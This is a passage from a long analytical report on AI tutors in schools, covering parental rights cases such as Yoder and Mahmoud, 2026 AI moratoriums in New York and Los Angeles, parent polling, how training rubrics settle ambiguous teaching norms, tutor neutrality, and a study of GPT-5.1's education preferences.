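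These provisions conflict when a parent wants something contrary to the required aims. Under Article 26, parents have the first right to choose, but education must promote tolerance whatever they choose. The covenant gives parents a narrower choice, which covers schools and religious and moral teaching but not every lesson. The UN committee that oversees the covenant accepts public school lessons on the history of religions and ethics if they are unbiased and objective. Where public schools teach a particular religion, the committee requires exemptions or alternatives.

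The children's convention changes the parents' role, because Article 5 treats them as guides to rights that belong to the child. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a tutor about other religions, and her parents have told the school they want no such conversations. The covenant supports the parents, since this is part of her moral and religious education. But Article 12 of the convention entitles her to a hearing, though not to the final say, and none of the three texts sets an age at which her view should prevail. Article 29 could support either side, because it makes respect for her parents and respect for other civilisations both aims of education.

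### Three American cases

American courts have tested parents' claims mostly under the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) arose from a Wisconsin law that required children to attend school until 16. Three fathers refused to send their 14- and 15-year-olds to school after eighth grade, and a local court fined them $5 each. Two of the fathers were Old Order Amish and one was a Conservative Amish Mennonite, according to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. They feared that high school would draw their children away from a religious life of farming and separation from the world.

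The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It accepted that the state needs informed, self-reliant citizens but thought one or two more years of school would add little. The Amish trained their teenagers in practical work, and their communities had supported themselves for centuries. The Court stressed that few other groups could make such a case and that a merely philosophical objection to modern life would not qualify. A parent who objects to an AI tutor because it weakens learning or collects data therefore cannot rely on *Yoder*.

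Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified about her wishes, and he wanted the courts to hear the other two. Feinberg thought two extra years of school would make little difference to the careers open to the children, so the case is a weaker test of an open future than it appears.

In Mozert v. Hawkins (1987), Christian parents in Hawkins County, Tennessee, objected to a series of reading textbooks that the schools used in grades one to eight. They found offensive material in 17 categories, including evolution, magic and pacifism. Some schools at first let their children use other books, but the board then required all students to use the series, and schools suspended children who refused. A trial judge allowed the children to leave reading class and study reading at home.

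A federal appeals court reversed that decision. Chief Judge Pierce Lively reasoned that the schools had exposed the children to ideas without making them affirm a belief or do anything their religion forbade. Judge Danny Boggs thought the requirement did burden the families' religion, but he agreed with the result because he thought Supreme Court precedent left the curriculum to school boards. The parents objected to particular stories, but they also didn't want their children making critical judgements where the Bible already gave the answer. Few AI tutors that ask pupils to justify their views could satisfy these parents.

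The public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The school board at first told parents when teachers would use the books and let children miss those lessons. It then withdrew both arrangements because the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to grant parents of several faiths a preliminary injunction. Until the litigation ends, the board must notify these parents before using these or similar books and let their children miss the lessons.

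Justice Samuel Alito's opinion applied *Yoder* well beyond the Amish, to instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs that parents want to pass on. The Court found such a threat because the books celebrated some views of marriage and gender and presented contrary views as hurtful, the children were young, and the board had encouraged teachers to reinforce the message. The Court did not accept that parents could solve the problem by teaching their own values after school or paying for private school. The board also let children opt out of other lessons, which weakened its claim that opting out of these would be too disruptive.

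The U.S. Supreme Court also held that calling a lesson mere "exposure" doesn't settle whether it burdens religion. A court could no longer dismiss the *Mozert* parents' claim on Lively's ground alone, though the parents might still lose. SCOTUSblog points out that the Court did not say exposing children to ideas contrary to their faith is unconstitutional in itself. Parents gained a right to withdraw their own children, but the books stayed in the classroom for everyone else.

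### Opting out of a lesson nobody has written

Suppose the seven-year-old asks a school's AI tutor for a story about a wedding, and the tutor writes one about two princes. Because the tutor wrote the story on request, no one at the school had read it or could have told the parents about it in advance. None of the three cases involved software, and it is an open legal question how *Mahmoud* applies to lessons that a model generates in conversation.

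Parents could borrow an argument from Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote separately in *Mahmoud*. The school board had made the storybooks part of everyday teaching and then complained that opt-outs were disruptive. Thomas called the disruption "a product of its own design" and warned against giving schools a "playbook for evading the First Amendment" (Howe, 2025, *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons*). A school that chooses a tutor with no fixed lessons has likewise made it hard for itself to give parents notice.

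The school could reply that the Montgomery board chose its books for their message, while this tutor only answered a child. One story looks more like exposure to a view than a campaign for it. But this defence depends on the tutor's system instruction. If the school or the developer told the tutor to promote a certain view of marriage whenever the subject came up, that instruction would resemble the board's guidance to teachers and would apply in every conversation.

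In her *Mahmoud* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor feared that requiring notice for every lesson that might touch a parent's beliefs would "impose impossible administrative burdens on schools", as quoted by Religion News Service. Giving notice is even harder when an AI tutor generates the lessons. But the tutor also makes it easier to excuse one child, because it can skip a topic for that child without a teacher having to find another room, so a school would have less reason to refuse to excuse them.

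The school could excuse the child from the tutor, but the child would lose help with maths because of a possible conversation about weddings. It could let each family block certain topics, but this would depend on the model recognising them and would also block a 15-year-old's own questions. Or it could send parents the transcripts, but they would learn about a lesson only after it had happened, and they might see a question the child wanted to keep private.

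New Mexico required schools to use Amira, software that listens to young children read aloud and flags their difficulties. According to *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, by the former Google executive Casap, parents in Santa Fe and Albuquerque pressed their districts to opt out, many of them worried about recordings of their children's voices, and the state now allows districts to do so. Casap warns that opting out could deprive struggling readers of early help. Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, while the previous screener flagged 45%. A district that opts out decides for every family, including those who wanted the screening.

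### New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City, the largest American school district, announced limits on pupils' use of generative AI, and Los Angeles, the second largest, disclosed a block already in place. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in 2022 and softened their position during 2023.

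New York's new policy followed months of pressure. According to Hidalgo's *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026), the city's first AI guidelines, issued in March, restricted nothing. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that campaigners petitioned for a two-year moratorium and that in June, 29 of the city council's 51 members signed a letter complaining that the city hadn't involved parents and teachers enough in the guidelines.

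| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote on AI |
| Pupils | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What it stops | Software in which pupils use generative AI, for one year | Generative AI on district devices, for the 2026–27 school year |
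| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |
| What comes next | A coalition including pupils, parents and teachers reports in April 2027 | A board committee recommends a policy by the end of the school year |

New York's high schools can teach with AI in limited ways. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) describes five pilots for at most 50,000 pupils, always under a trained teacher, and two 45-minute lessons a year about AI for all high school pupils. One pilot uses Edia, a maths program that coaches pupils step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. Pupils may use it in class for 20 minutes a week, "never homework", according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools). The city bans companion chatbots in every grade. It exempts assistive technology for pupils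 with disabilities, and English learners keep the tools they need.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave reasons about both aims and evidence. He wanted children to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" and to learn through relationships with teachers. He also said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies with something to gain (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). A good independent trial with eight-year-olds could answer his point about evidence, but it wouldn't settle how much a city should value struggle and human contact. Voters and their representatives have a claim to decide that.

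In Los Angeles, the elected school board voted in April to require limits on screen time, and in June it unanimously adopted them. The June resolution set no limits on AI but created a committee to recommend an AI policy. At the committee's first meeting, administrators revealed that they had already blocked generative AI for all pupils. Pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Parents who had come to the meeting to demand a moratorium thanked the district instead.

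*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that board member Nick Melvoin didn't object to the block, but told the meeting that it "didn't really come from the board". On Gutmann's account, he was right to be uncomfortable, because a change this large needed a public decision by people whom voters can remove, even if the board would have chosen the same rule. The administrators may have had the expertise to judge the risks, and they said they were acting in the spirit of the screen-time vote, but neither could replace that decision.

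The parents' campaigns also differ from the claims in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud*, which concerned the parents' own children. A mother can rely on her authority as a parent to keep her own child away from a tutor, but when she campaigns to remove it from every classroom, she acts as a citizen, and her claim is no stronger than that of a citizen who wants to keep it. A family that wants a seventh grader to have an AI maths tutor in a New York classroom now can't get one. Families still decide what happens at home. Los Angeles has no policy on what pupils do with AI on their own devices, though its filter still works if they sign in with a school account.

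Officials who can set rules on AI in schools may not control the software that schools use. In November, Google said that schools that turned off AI would also lose its search engine, because it had built the two together. *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) reports that Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power to dictate how New York teaches. Google replied that schools would control which services to switch on. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Los Angeles then blocked Google's AI features without a formal announcement, which again surprised parents and pupils.

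### What parents say they want

Parents across the country hold more mixed views than the campaigns suggest. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,528 parents of public school pupils online from 7 to 11 September. Rubin reports in *Survey* that 77% wanted schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively, and 71% supported banning pupils from using AI chatbots throughout the school day. These figures total 148%, so if every parent answered both questions, at least 48% held both views.

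The two positions are compatible. A teacher can show a class how a chatbot makes mistakes without giving each pupil one, and parents may want lessons about AI while distrusting lessons from it. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favours tighter rules on AI, got a result that looks like the opposite of the 77%. Its *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reports that 75% of 2,000 parents surveyed in July favoured pausing the introduction of AI into schools. The survey asked whether parents supported or opposed a pause, but didn't separate a reading tutor from a lesson on spotting fake photographs.

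The polling company Survation surveyed 1,251 British parents in December 2025 for a group of education unions, which had an interest in the result. Asked who should have the most weight in decisions about AI in education, 38% chose educators, 18% the government and 7% technology companies, according to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. NEU's *Parents back unions' urgent call to make education staff central* reports that only 38% said they had been consulted about AI in their own child's education, and that 58% of those who had not been consulted wanted a say. Many of these parents would trust a teacher to set up the tutor but would want to be asked first.

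## When the norms of teaching are ambiguous

A teacher who sets up an AI tutor has to give it instructions, and many of these would be norms, the shared expectations about how teachers and learners should behave. For instance, teachers don't do a pupil's homework, and pupils answer a teacher's questions. Most teachers learn these norms from other teachers and never see them written down. Software needs them stated more definitely, and anyone who tries to do this can run into three separate problems.

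Some norms are vague. "Don't give too much help" is clear in extreme cases, but experienced teachers disagree about many cases in between, even after reading the whole conversation. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked teachers to comment on transcripts of real tutoring for TutorMoments, a test of AI tutors. In one transcript, a child said at the start of a problem that they didn't need help, but the tutor led them through every step with guiding questions. Developers often train tutors to ask such questions, but the teacher who read this exchange thought the questions took away the child's chance to make sense of the problem alone.

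Other norms are clear but conflict. A tutor should let pupils find their own mistakes, but it should also make sure mistakes are corrected, and it can't do both with one minute of the lesson left.

Norms also change with the subject, the pupil's age and the culture, though they may be clear to everybody within each setting. Correcting a pupil's spelling is a courtesy in a history lesson, but in a spelling lesson it does the pupil's work for them. A seven-year-old can expect help with the word "through", but a 14-year-old usually can't. A pupil who disputes the teacher's method seems interested in one classroom and rude in another.

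| Trouble | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "Too much help" | Somebody draws a line |
| Conflict | Let pupils find mistakes, but don't let mistakes stand | Somebody decides which norm gives way, and when |
| Change of setting | Correcting spelling in history and in a spelling lesson | The tutor finds out which setting it is in |
| Disagreement about aims | Exam drill or an algebra puzzle | None of these, because people want different results |

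Two teachers can share every aim and still face the first three troubles. If both want only that their pupils can solve equations unaided by June, they may still disagree about whether a worked example is too much help. Evidence could resolve their disagreement, since they agree on what success would look like. A parent who wants good marks and a teacher who wants understanding may instead agree exactly on what "giving the answer" means but disagree about whether the tutor should do it. In practice the troubles occur together, and people who want different things from school often argue about the meaning of a word like "cheating".

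### The same hint in two classrooms

Suppose the tutor tells the 14-year-old with the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 to multiply out the bracket and then move the x terms to one side. This is teaching if the teacher set the homework as practice and told the class to get help when stuck, but cheating if the homework counts towards the final grade and the teacher told everyone to work alone. Both teachers want "your own work", and the tutor can't tell from the pupil's message which class the pupil is in.

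The rules school systems set in 2026 also differ on this hint. At ten at night, a school's tutor in England would be allowed to give it, but New York's maths coach, which pupils may use only in class, would not. In Los Angeles, the pupil could get the hint on a phone but not on a school laptop.

These rules cover the software that schools provide, but they don't define what counts as cheating on a particular worksheet. Teachers usually decide that. They could label each assignment "alone", "hints allowed" or "any help", and a tutor that could read the label would no longer have to guess how much help is allowed. This works for a tutor that the school runs, but a chatbot that the pupil finds at home would have to rely on what the pupil tells it.

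Labels don't make the terms less vague. A pupil who types "is it 12?" may have spent ten minutes on the problem or none. Macina and colleagues instruct the tutor to count a guess as an attempt, along with a written step, a proposed method or a description of a dead end, but not the question "How do I do this?" A pupil who discovers such a rule can type any number to get a hint. A stricter rule might require a line of working, but then a pupil who can't write the first line couldn't get a hint.

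Researchers who study how students seek help classify requests by purpose. *Instrumental* help-seeking means asking for just enough help to stay in control of the task, while *executive* help-seeking means getting someone else to do it. Executive help-seeking comes close to what most teachers mean by cheating, but a tutor can't see a student's purpose, and "show me the next step" could be either kind of request.

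Learners are also supposed to follow norms, and they follow fewer of them with a machine. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) scored 9,490 conversations for how much the tutor guided the student and how far the student went along with it. Four of their nine collections came from benchmarks, the standard tests for AI tutors, and five from chatbots that real students used. The real students went along less, often ignoring the chatbot's question and continuing with their own request. Neagu and colleagues suggest that this is easy because ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences, whereas ignoring a teacher looks rude.

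They also argue that bypassing a hint isn't necessarily bad, since the student may be trying to learn something other than what the tutor assumed. A university student revising for an exam might already understand the rest of the material and need only one formula. The same behaviour on a graded assignment could be dishonest, but a score for how closely students follow the tutor would be the same in both cases.

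### Which pupil should the teacher see first?

Some classroom software directs the teacher as well as the pupils: it tracks everyone's work and flags who needs attention. In *The rise of automated teaching technologies*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn compares choosing whom the teacher should help first to choosing whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. He asks whether the system should send the teacher first to a struggling girl who rarely attends and will probably fail, or to the boy at the top of the class. He also asks whether it should prioritise a group that is coasting or a single pupil who is excelling, and what should happen if that pupil is in tears.

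Most teachers would accept the norm "help whoever needs it most", but "need" is vague. The girl is furthest behind. The boy may need only one explanation to grasp an idea that nobody at home can teach him, and the crying pupil's need has nothing to do with mathematics. The norm also conflicts with another, that every pupil should get a share of the teacher's attention. If the girl is first on the list every day, the boy never gets a visit. The right order may also change in the week before an exam, when a teacher might start with pupils who are close to passing.

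Part of the dilemma is a disagreement about aims, and a better definition of need would not resolve that disagreement. If a school's main aim is for everyone to reach an adequate level, the teacher should perhaps start with whoever is just below that level. If its main aim is to benefit the least advantaged, she should start with the girl.

According to Selwyn, teachers quickly lose patience with these scenarios and call them insultingly simple. They want to know about the pupils' personalities and home lives, the task, the time of year and what sort of day everyone has had. He concludes that probably nobody could write down what a teacher should do in such a case, let alone turn it into rules for software.

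The teachers' complaint shows only that the system lacks facts that a teacher has. A school could easily supply some of them, such as the time of year, but pupils might reasonably object to software knowing about their home lives. Even with all these facts, a designer would still have to put somebody first, as a teacher does when she crosses the room. Her choice affects one lesson, and she can choose differently tomorrow, whereas a designer's ranking rule settles the choice the same way in every classroom that uses the software.

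The designer could drop the ranking and show only what each pupil is stuck on and for how long, which would leave the decision to the teacher. The designer would still influence that decision by choosing what to show. A teacher who relies on a screen that shows wrong answers but not distress will tend to go to the pupils who are getting answers wrong.

### Fast and slow learners

When software teaches pupils directly, nobody has to wait for the teacher, so treating everyone fairly looks easier. In *mastery learning*, each pupil practises a skill until they master it, then moves on. Slow learners get more practice, and fast learners skip exercises they no longer need.

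Suppose, for example, that each problem gives a fast learner a 40% chance of learning the skill and a slow learner a 10% chance. The problems are true-or-false questions, so pupils without the skill guess right half the time, and pupils with it are always right. One program gives every pupil five problems. Another uses a common mastery rule and moves pupils on after three right answers in a row.

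| Rule | Average problems, fast learner | Average problems, slow learner | Fast learners who end with the skill | Slow learners who end with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five problems each | 5 | 5 | 92% | 41% |
| Three right in a row | 4.6 | 7.9 | 95% | 64% |

The mastery rule narrows the gap from 51 percentage points to 31. But 36% of slow learners move on without the skill after a run of lucky guesses, compared with 5% of fast learners. Slow learners spend longer guessing, so the same rule gives them more chances of a lucky run.

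Shayan Doroudi and Emma Brunskill found this pattern in simulations in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019). Using knowledge tracing to decide when pupils move on was much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice, but it could still serve slower and faster learners unequally if its model of learning was inaccurate. One cause of inaccuracy is fitting a single model to all pupils' data. The model's learning rate then falls between those of the two groups, so the program overestimates slow learners' progress and gives fast learners practice they don't need.

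In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) address this with a model that adapts to each pupil during the lesson. They report that its exercises were more effective and more equitable than those from standard Bayesian knowledge tracing. They call a tutoring system equitable if it brings each student to the most knowledge possible in the least time. This is a reasonable reading of "treat pupils fairly", but a system could satisfy it while the gaps between pupils widened over the year, as long as no pupil could have learned faster, so a school that wants to close those gaps means something else by fairness.

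"Mastered" is vague too. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools. When the software required mastery, meaning three correct answers in a row, more students achieved it, but the requirement alone did not improve their scores on a test a week later. Combining it with AI help after mistakes produced the most encouraging test results, though those gains were only marginally significant and appeared mainly on material the students had practised. If a teacher uses "mastered fractions" to mean that a pupil can still do them next week, three correct answers in a row is a poor measure of mastery.

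### Turning norms into training

Developers have two main ways to train a model on norms like these. One is to write principles in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts answers, criticises and revises them using a list of principles, and then learns from the revisions. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements replace human raters' choices in preference training.

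For a tutor, the list might include adapting to each pupil, encouraging critical thinking, and helping pupils learn with others. Almost any teacher would approve of each item, but it's hard to judge a lesson that does well on most of them and badly on one. A one-to-one tutor, for example, can't do much about learning with others. The developer could separate principles that a tutor must always satisfy from ones that are merely desirable, but would have to decide which are which, because theories of learning don't specify this. A model that grades its answers against the list measures only how well they comply with it. Testing whether the list is any good requires comparing what pupils learn from tutors trained on different lists.

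The other way is a rubric, a list of qualities that a judge model scores. The tutor-training recipe *PEARL* works like this:

1. The tutor holds eight separate conversations about the same problem with a simulated student, who starts each one with the same knowledge and habits.
2. A judge model scores every conversation on eight dimensions: accuracy, not leaking the answer, completeness, keeping the material manageable, guiding by questions, prompting reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An unfinished conversation gets zero on all of them.
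3. A program rounds each dimension's score to one of five grades and takes off a little if the conversation ran longer than the shortest finished one.
4. The program compares each conversation with the group's average on every dimension, then averages the eight results with equal weight. Training makes the tutor more likely to repeat the conversations that come out ahead.

### How wording, weights and judges settle the ambiguity

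The procedure assigns each conversation a single number. In doing so, it settles what every vague term means and which side prevails in every conflict, possibly without anyone having discussed these decisions with a teacher or parent.

*PEARL* and Macina and colleagues' paper both aim for a tutor that doesn't give away the solution, but they train for different rules. In *PEARL*, the judge marks a tutor down for revealing the answer "prematurely". Direct explanation may be appropriate once the student has made "sufficient attempts", remains stuck or explicitly asks for an explanation. The rubric gives no number of attempts, so the judge model decides what is sufficient. If a student opens with "how do I do this?", the judge could treat that as a request for an explanation and accept a tutor that names the method. Macina and colleagues' judge would reject the same reply.

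Not leaking the answer makes up an eighth of PEARL's reward. It counts for much less in the scoring scheme that Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) started from in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*. They gave useful guidance a weight of 1, not revealing the answer 0.25 and an encouraging tone 0.05. They deliberately kept the weight for not revealing the answer low because they think revealing it is undesirable early on but necessary when a student is clearly stuck. A reply that reveals the correct answer loses only 0.125 of a possible 4.55 points.

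Human annotators didn't always agree with the weighted totals. In one dialogue, a student worked out 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. A reply that reminded the student to multiply before adding scored 4.55, and "Great try! What was your first step?" scored 3.30. The annotators preferred the question. Petukhova and Kochmar then added training examples in which a language model had rewritten replies to improve one quality at a time. Their best models matched the annotators' preferences on 74% of pairs, up from 68% for the same model trained on the weighted scores alone.

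Guiding pupils patiently can conflict with not wasting their time, and PEARL settles this conflict with a deduction for length. Adding the deduction cut the average conversation from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and lowered the guidance score from 93.3 to 88.6. The average score over all eight dimensions rose slightly, so the change was an improvement by PEARL's own measure, though a teacher with patient pupils and plenty of time might disagree.

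PEARL's judge was trained on 803,000 examples labelled by another model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On 300 pairs of conversations, the judge agreed with teachers about which one they preferred 82% of the time, but only 69% of the time when the two were close in quality. Two teachers compared each pair and resolved their disagreements by discussion, so the 82% measures agreement with their joint verdict and doesn't show how often they first disagreed.

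The winner can also depend on the judge. PEARL's own judge gave PEARL's tutor an average score of 92.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 an average of 91.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored GPT-5.1 higher, at 85.7 to 84.2. Teachers who compared conversations without knowing which model was which also favoured GPT-5.1, by 52% to 38%, with the rest ties.

Human judges bring their own preferences. Petukhova and Kochmar's four annotators all had at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing, but they disagreed about how to reply to a student who thought 60 miles per hour was fast enough for a driver to cover the last 90 miles home in one hour. Three preferred a reply asking whether driving at 60 for the whole trip would get him home on time. The fourth preferred a reply pointing out that only an hour remained. A majority vote would record only that the first reply won. Petukhova and Kochmar attribute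 the split to different teaching preferences and say the choice should ideally depend on the student's confidence and persistence. They add that teachers with other philosophies, students of other ages or people from other cultures might rank the qualities differently.

Both teams describe these choices in their papers, but a school that buys a tutor "trained not to give away answers" is unlikely to see them.

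### Would imitating teachers avoid the problem?

A developer could train a model to do what human tutors do instead of trying to write norms down. TutorMoments gives some idea of what the model would learn. Its preview contains 462 transcripts of one-to-one lessons, almost all in maths, with American children in grades 2 to 7. According to Macina and colleagues, roughly 29% of the human tutors' moves were telling answers or co-solving. Co-solving means the tutor works through the problem with the child but does much of the thinking.

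In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues treat explaining as a form of support and penalise it only when it takes over more of the child's work than the moment requires. By that standard, the tutors avoided helping too much in 49.6% of the moments tested. They gave suitable support in 45.8% of the moments that called for support, and suitable challenge in only 18.2% of those that called for challenge.

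The tutors were trained volunteers and college students in a work-study programme, so these scores don't represent teachers in general. *TutorMoments* (2026), the research institute Ai2's introduction to the benchmark, also points out that the teachers who picked the moments were looking for places where tutoring could have gone better. A developer would want to imitate better tutors, or the same tutors at better moments, but selecting them requires a standard of good tutoring, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

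Experienced teachers don't fully agree on that standard. Zhang and colleagues recruited 27, all with more than three years of maths teaching. When several of them judged whether a moment called for support, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for challenge. Some may have been judging different points in the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues think the disagreement probably also reflects real differences in judgement. The benchmark uses the majority view and leaves out ties. If two of three teachers wanted a challenge, a tutor that offers only support fails, even though it did what the third teacher recommended.

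How accurate an AI judge looks also depends on how many teachers must object before help counts as "too much". Zhang and colleagues compared teachers' comments with the verdicts of a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8. At least one teacher had made the same complaint in 72% of the cases where the model found too much help, but two or more had done so in only 36%.

Imitating transcripts of human tutors can still preserve good habits that nobody thought to put in a reward. Ai2 found that human tutors used more varied strategies than models that had been told about the trade-off between support and challenge, and were much more likely to step back and let a child work alone. Macina and colleagues' tutor lost that last habit because their reward gave it no value.

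Tutoring transcripts often don't record the reasons for a tutor's choices. A transcript may show a tutor explaining a step without showing whether the child was tired, the lesson was nearly over or the tutor had run out of patience. A model trained on such transcripts could give the same explanation to a rested child with forty minutes left.

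## Whether a tutor can be neutral

A developer who doesn't want to settle arguments between teachers and parents might try to build a tutor that takes no side, but that tutor would still have to respond to the pupil in some way. Suppose the 14-year-old gets 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 wrong for the third time and types "I'm too stupid for this". The tutor could comfort the pupil, suggest talking to a parent or teacher, or go straight to the next hint. Some people think that anyone who teaches a child should respond to the child's feelings. Others think that comfort from software is fake, or that it teaches children to look for comfort in the wrong place.

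### Aim, justification and effects

Philosophers mostly discuss neutrality as a duty of governments, whose citizens hold rival *conceptions of the good*, or views about what makes a life worthwhile. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, an article from 2012, describes three versions of this duty:

- **Neutrality of aim:** the government adopts no policy in order to make a particular conception more or less successful.
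- **Neutrality of justification:** the government's fundamental reason for a policy doesn't involve a judgement about the value of a particular conception.
- **Neutrality of effects:** no policy makes one conception more successful than its rivals, compared with a suitable baseline, unless other policies make up the difference.

A government that supports a dwindling religion only to keep the peace is trying to help that religion, so its aim isn't neutral. Its justification is still neutral, because the government hasn't judged the religion to be true or valuable.

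A company could easily make its tutor neutral in aim. It might have the tutor comfort pupils because frustrated pupils stop working, not to promote the idea that machines should comfort children. Another company might leave this out because its model comforts pupils clumsily.

Neutrality of justification is harder. A company can say that comfort keeps pupils working without claiming that comfort from a machine is good in itself. But a parent who finds such comfort fake can object that the company counted finished exercises and gave no weight to the parent's worry. Even without judging whether the parent is right, the company decided how much that worry matters.

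No tutor could be neutral in its effects. A pupil who gets comfort from a tutor every evening may come to rely on software when upset, while a pupil who gets only hints may conclude that feelings have no place in maths. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible even for a state, because its schools inevitably influence which ways of life people find attractive. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that even taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger. Similarly, a tutor that ignores the pupil's remark leaves the pupil with whatever support there is at home, if any.

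Patten thinks that neutrality of aim and justification are too weak. A government could satisfy both and still make the majority's religion official, if it did so only to strengthen its own authority. He considers neutrality of effects too strict, because even basic freedoms make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain. He proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which requires a government to help or hinder rival conceptions equally. For example, a town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few residents want to play cricket to hold a game.

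A tutor could come close to neutrality by letting each family choose whether it responds to a pupil's feelings with comfort, with referral to a person, or not at all, and by making all three options equally easy to select. The developer would still need to set a default for families who never open the settings. Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. If a pupil writes about self-harm, the tutor should direct them to a person, whatever setting the family chose.

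Comfort can also mean several things. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to measure emotional support from language models, divides that support into soothing, reframing and endorsing. A tutor could soothe the 14-year-old by calling the frustration understandable, or reframe the mistake by explaining that many people trip over brackets. It could also endorse the pupil's account by agreeing that the teacher set an unfair exercise. A parent who objects to the endorsement might still accept the remark about brackets, which is close to a maths hint.

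In its standards, England's government expects school AI products to detect signs of distress, including negative emotional cues in what pupils write, according to Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools*. Schools Week reports that products should also flag concerning behaviour to the staff responsible for child protection. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) similarly proposes that, in lessons, the tutor should pause and hand control to the teacher when a pupil becomes too frustrated. This could work in a classroom, but a pupil using the tutor at night may have no teacher available to take over.

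Evidence about learning is also relevant to the choice. *Decoding Student Minds* (2025) cites work in which combining emotional support with help on the material improved both learning and well-being. Such results might persuade someone who thought comfort was a distraction, but they wouldn't address the objection that it is wrong for software to simulate concern for a child.

### Forty-eight principles and 102,960 choices

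*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) investigated whether a widely used model takes sides on questions like these. The study began with a *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Ten experts, from fields such as educational science, computer science and inclusion research, spent half a day discussing what values an AI system needs before anyone uses it for teaching, and produced 48 principles.

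A panel of 23 experts then rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted a principle as agreed if at least 70% of them rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. By this standard, the experts agreed on 29 of the 48 principles, including all seven about how people learn, such as letting learners build up knowledge actively and treating mistakes as chances to learn. Seventeen of the experts took part in a third round, which brought agreement on two more.

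The panel also ranked four profiles for an AI system, each emphasising either the learning process, collaboration, individual development or achievement. No expert ranked the achievement-oriented profile first, and 81.8% ranked it last. This agreement may reflect who was on the panel. Pupils who need a certain mark to enter an advanced class might have ranked achievement higher, as might parents who choose schools by test scores.

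To test the model, Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. In one scenario, the AI shows several examples and asks the learner to look for a pattern, while in another it explains the whole rule before any practice. In early December 2025, Autenrieth gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 every possible pair of the 144 scenarios, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond only with "A" or "B". The test presented each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 choices.

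Autenrieth summarised the choices with a *utility model*, which gives every scenario a score for how strongly GPT-5.1 tends to choose it. A score of this kind describes a pattern of choices and doesn't show that the model wants anything. The version Autenrieth used goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each scenario an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows the model's choice to vary between repetitions. The probability of choosing x over y is

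P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σ²x + σ²y))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a variance of 1, the value in brackets is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71, and the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each half the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until these predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

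In 92.79% of pairs, the fitted scores correctly predicted which scenario GPT-5.1 chose more often. Autenrieth also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen triplets contained one, whereas random answers would produce cycles in about a quarter of triplets. In 74% of pairs, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times.

Some of this coherence was easy to achieve. The highest score, +6.62, went to adapting material automatically for learners with impaired vision, and the lowest, −9.65, to portraying Western culture as superior. In more than a fifth of all pairs, one scenario followed some principle and the other contradicted some principle, and a model doesn't need a subtle view of education to choose consistently between those.

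### Where the experts disagreed

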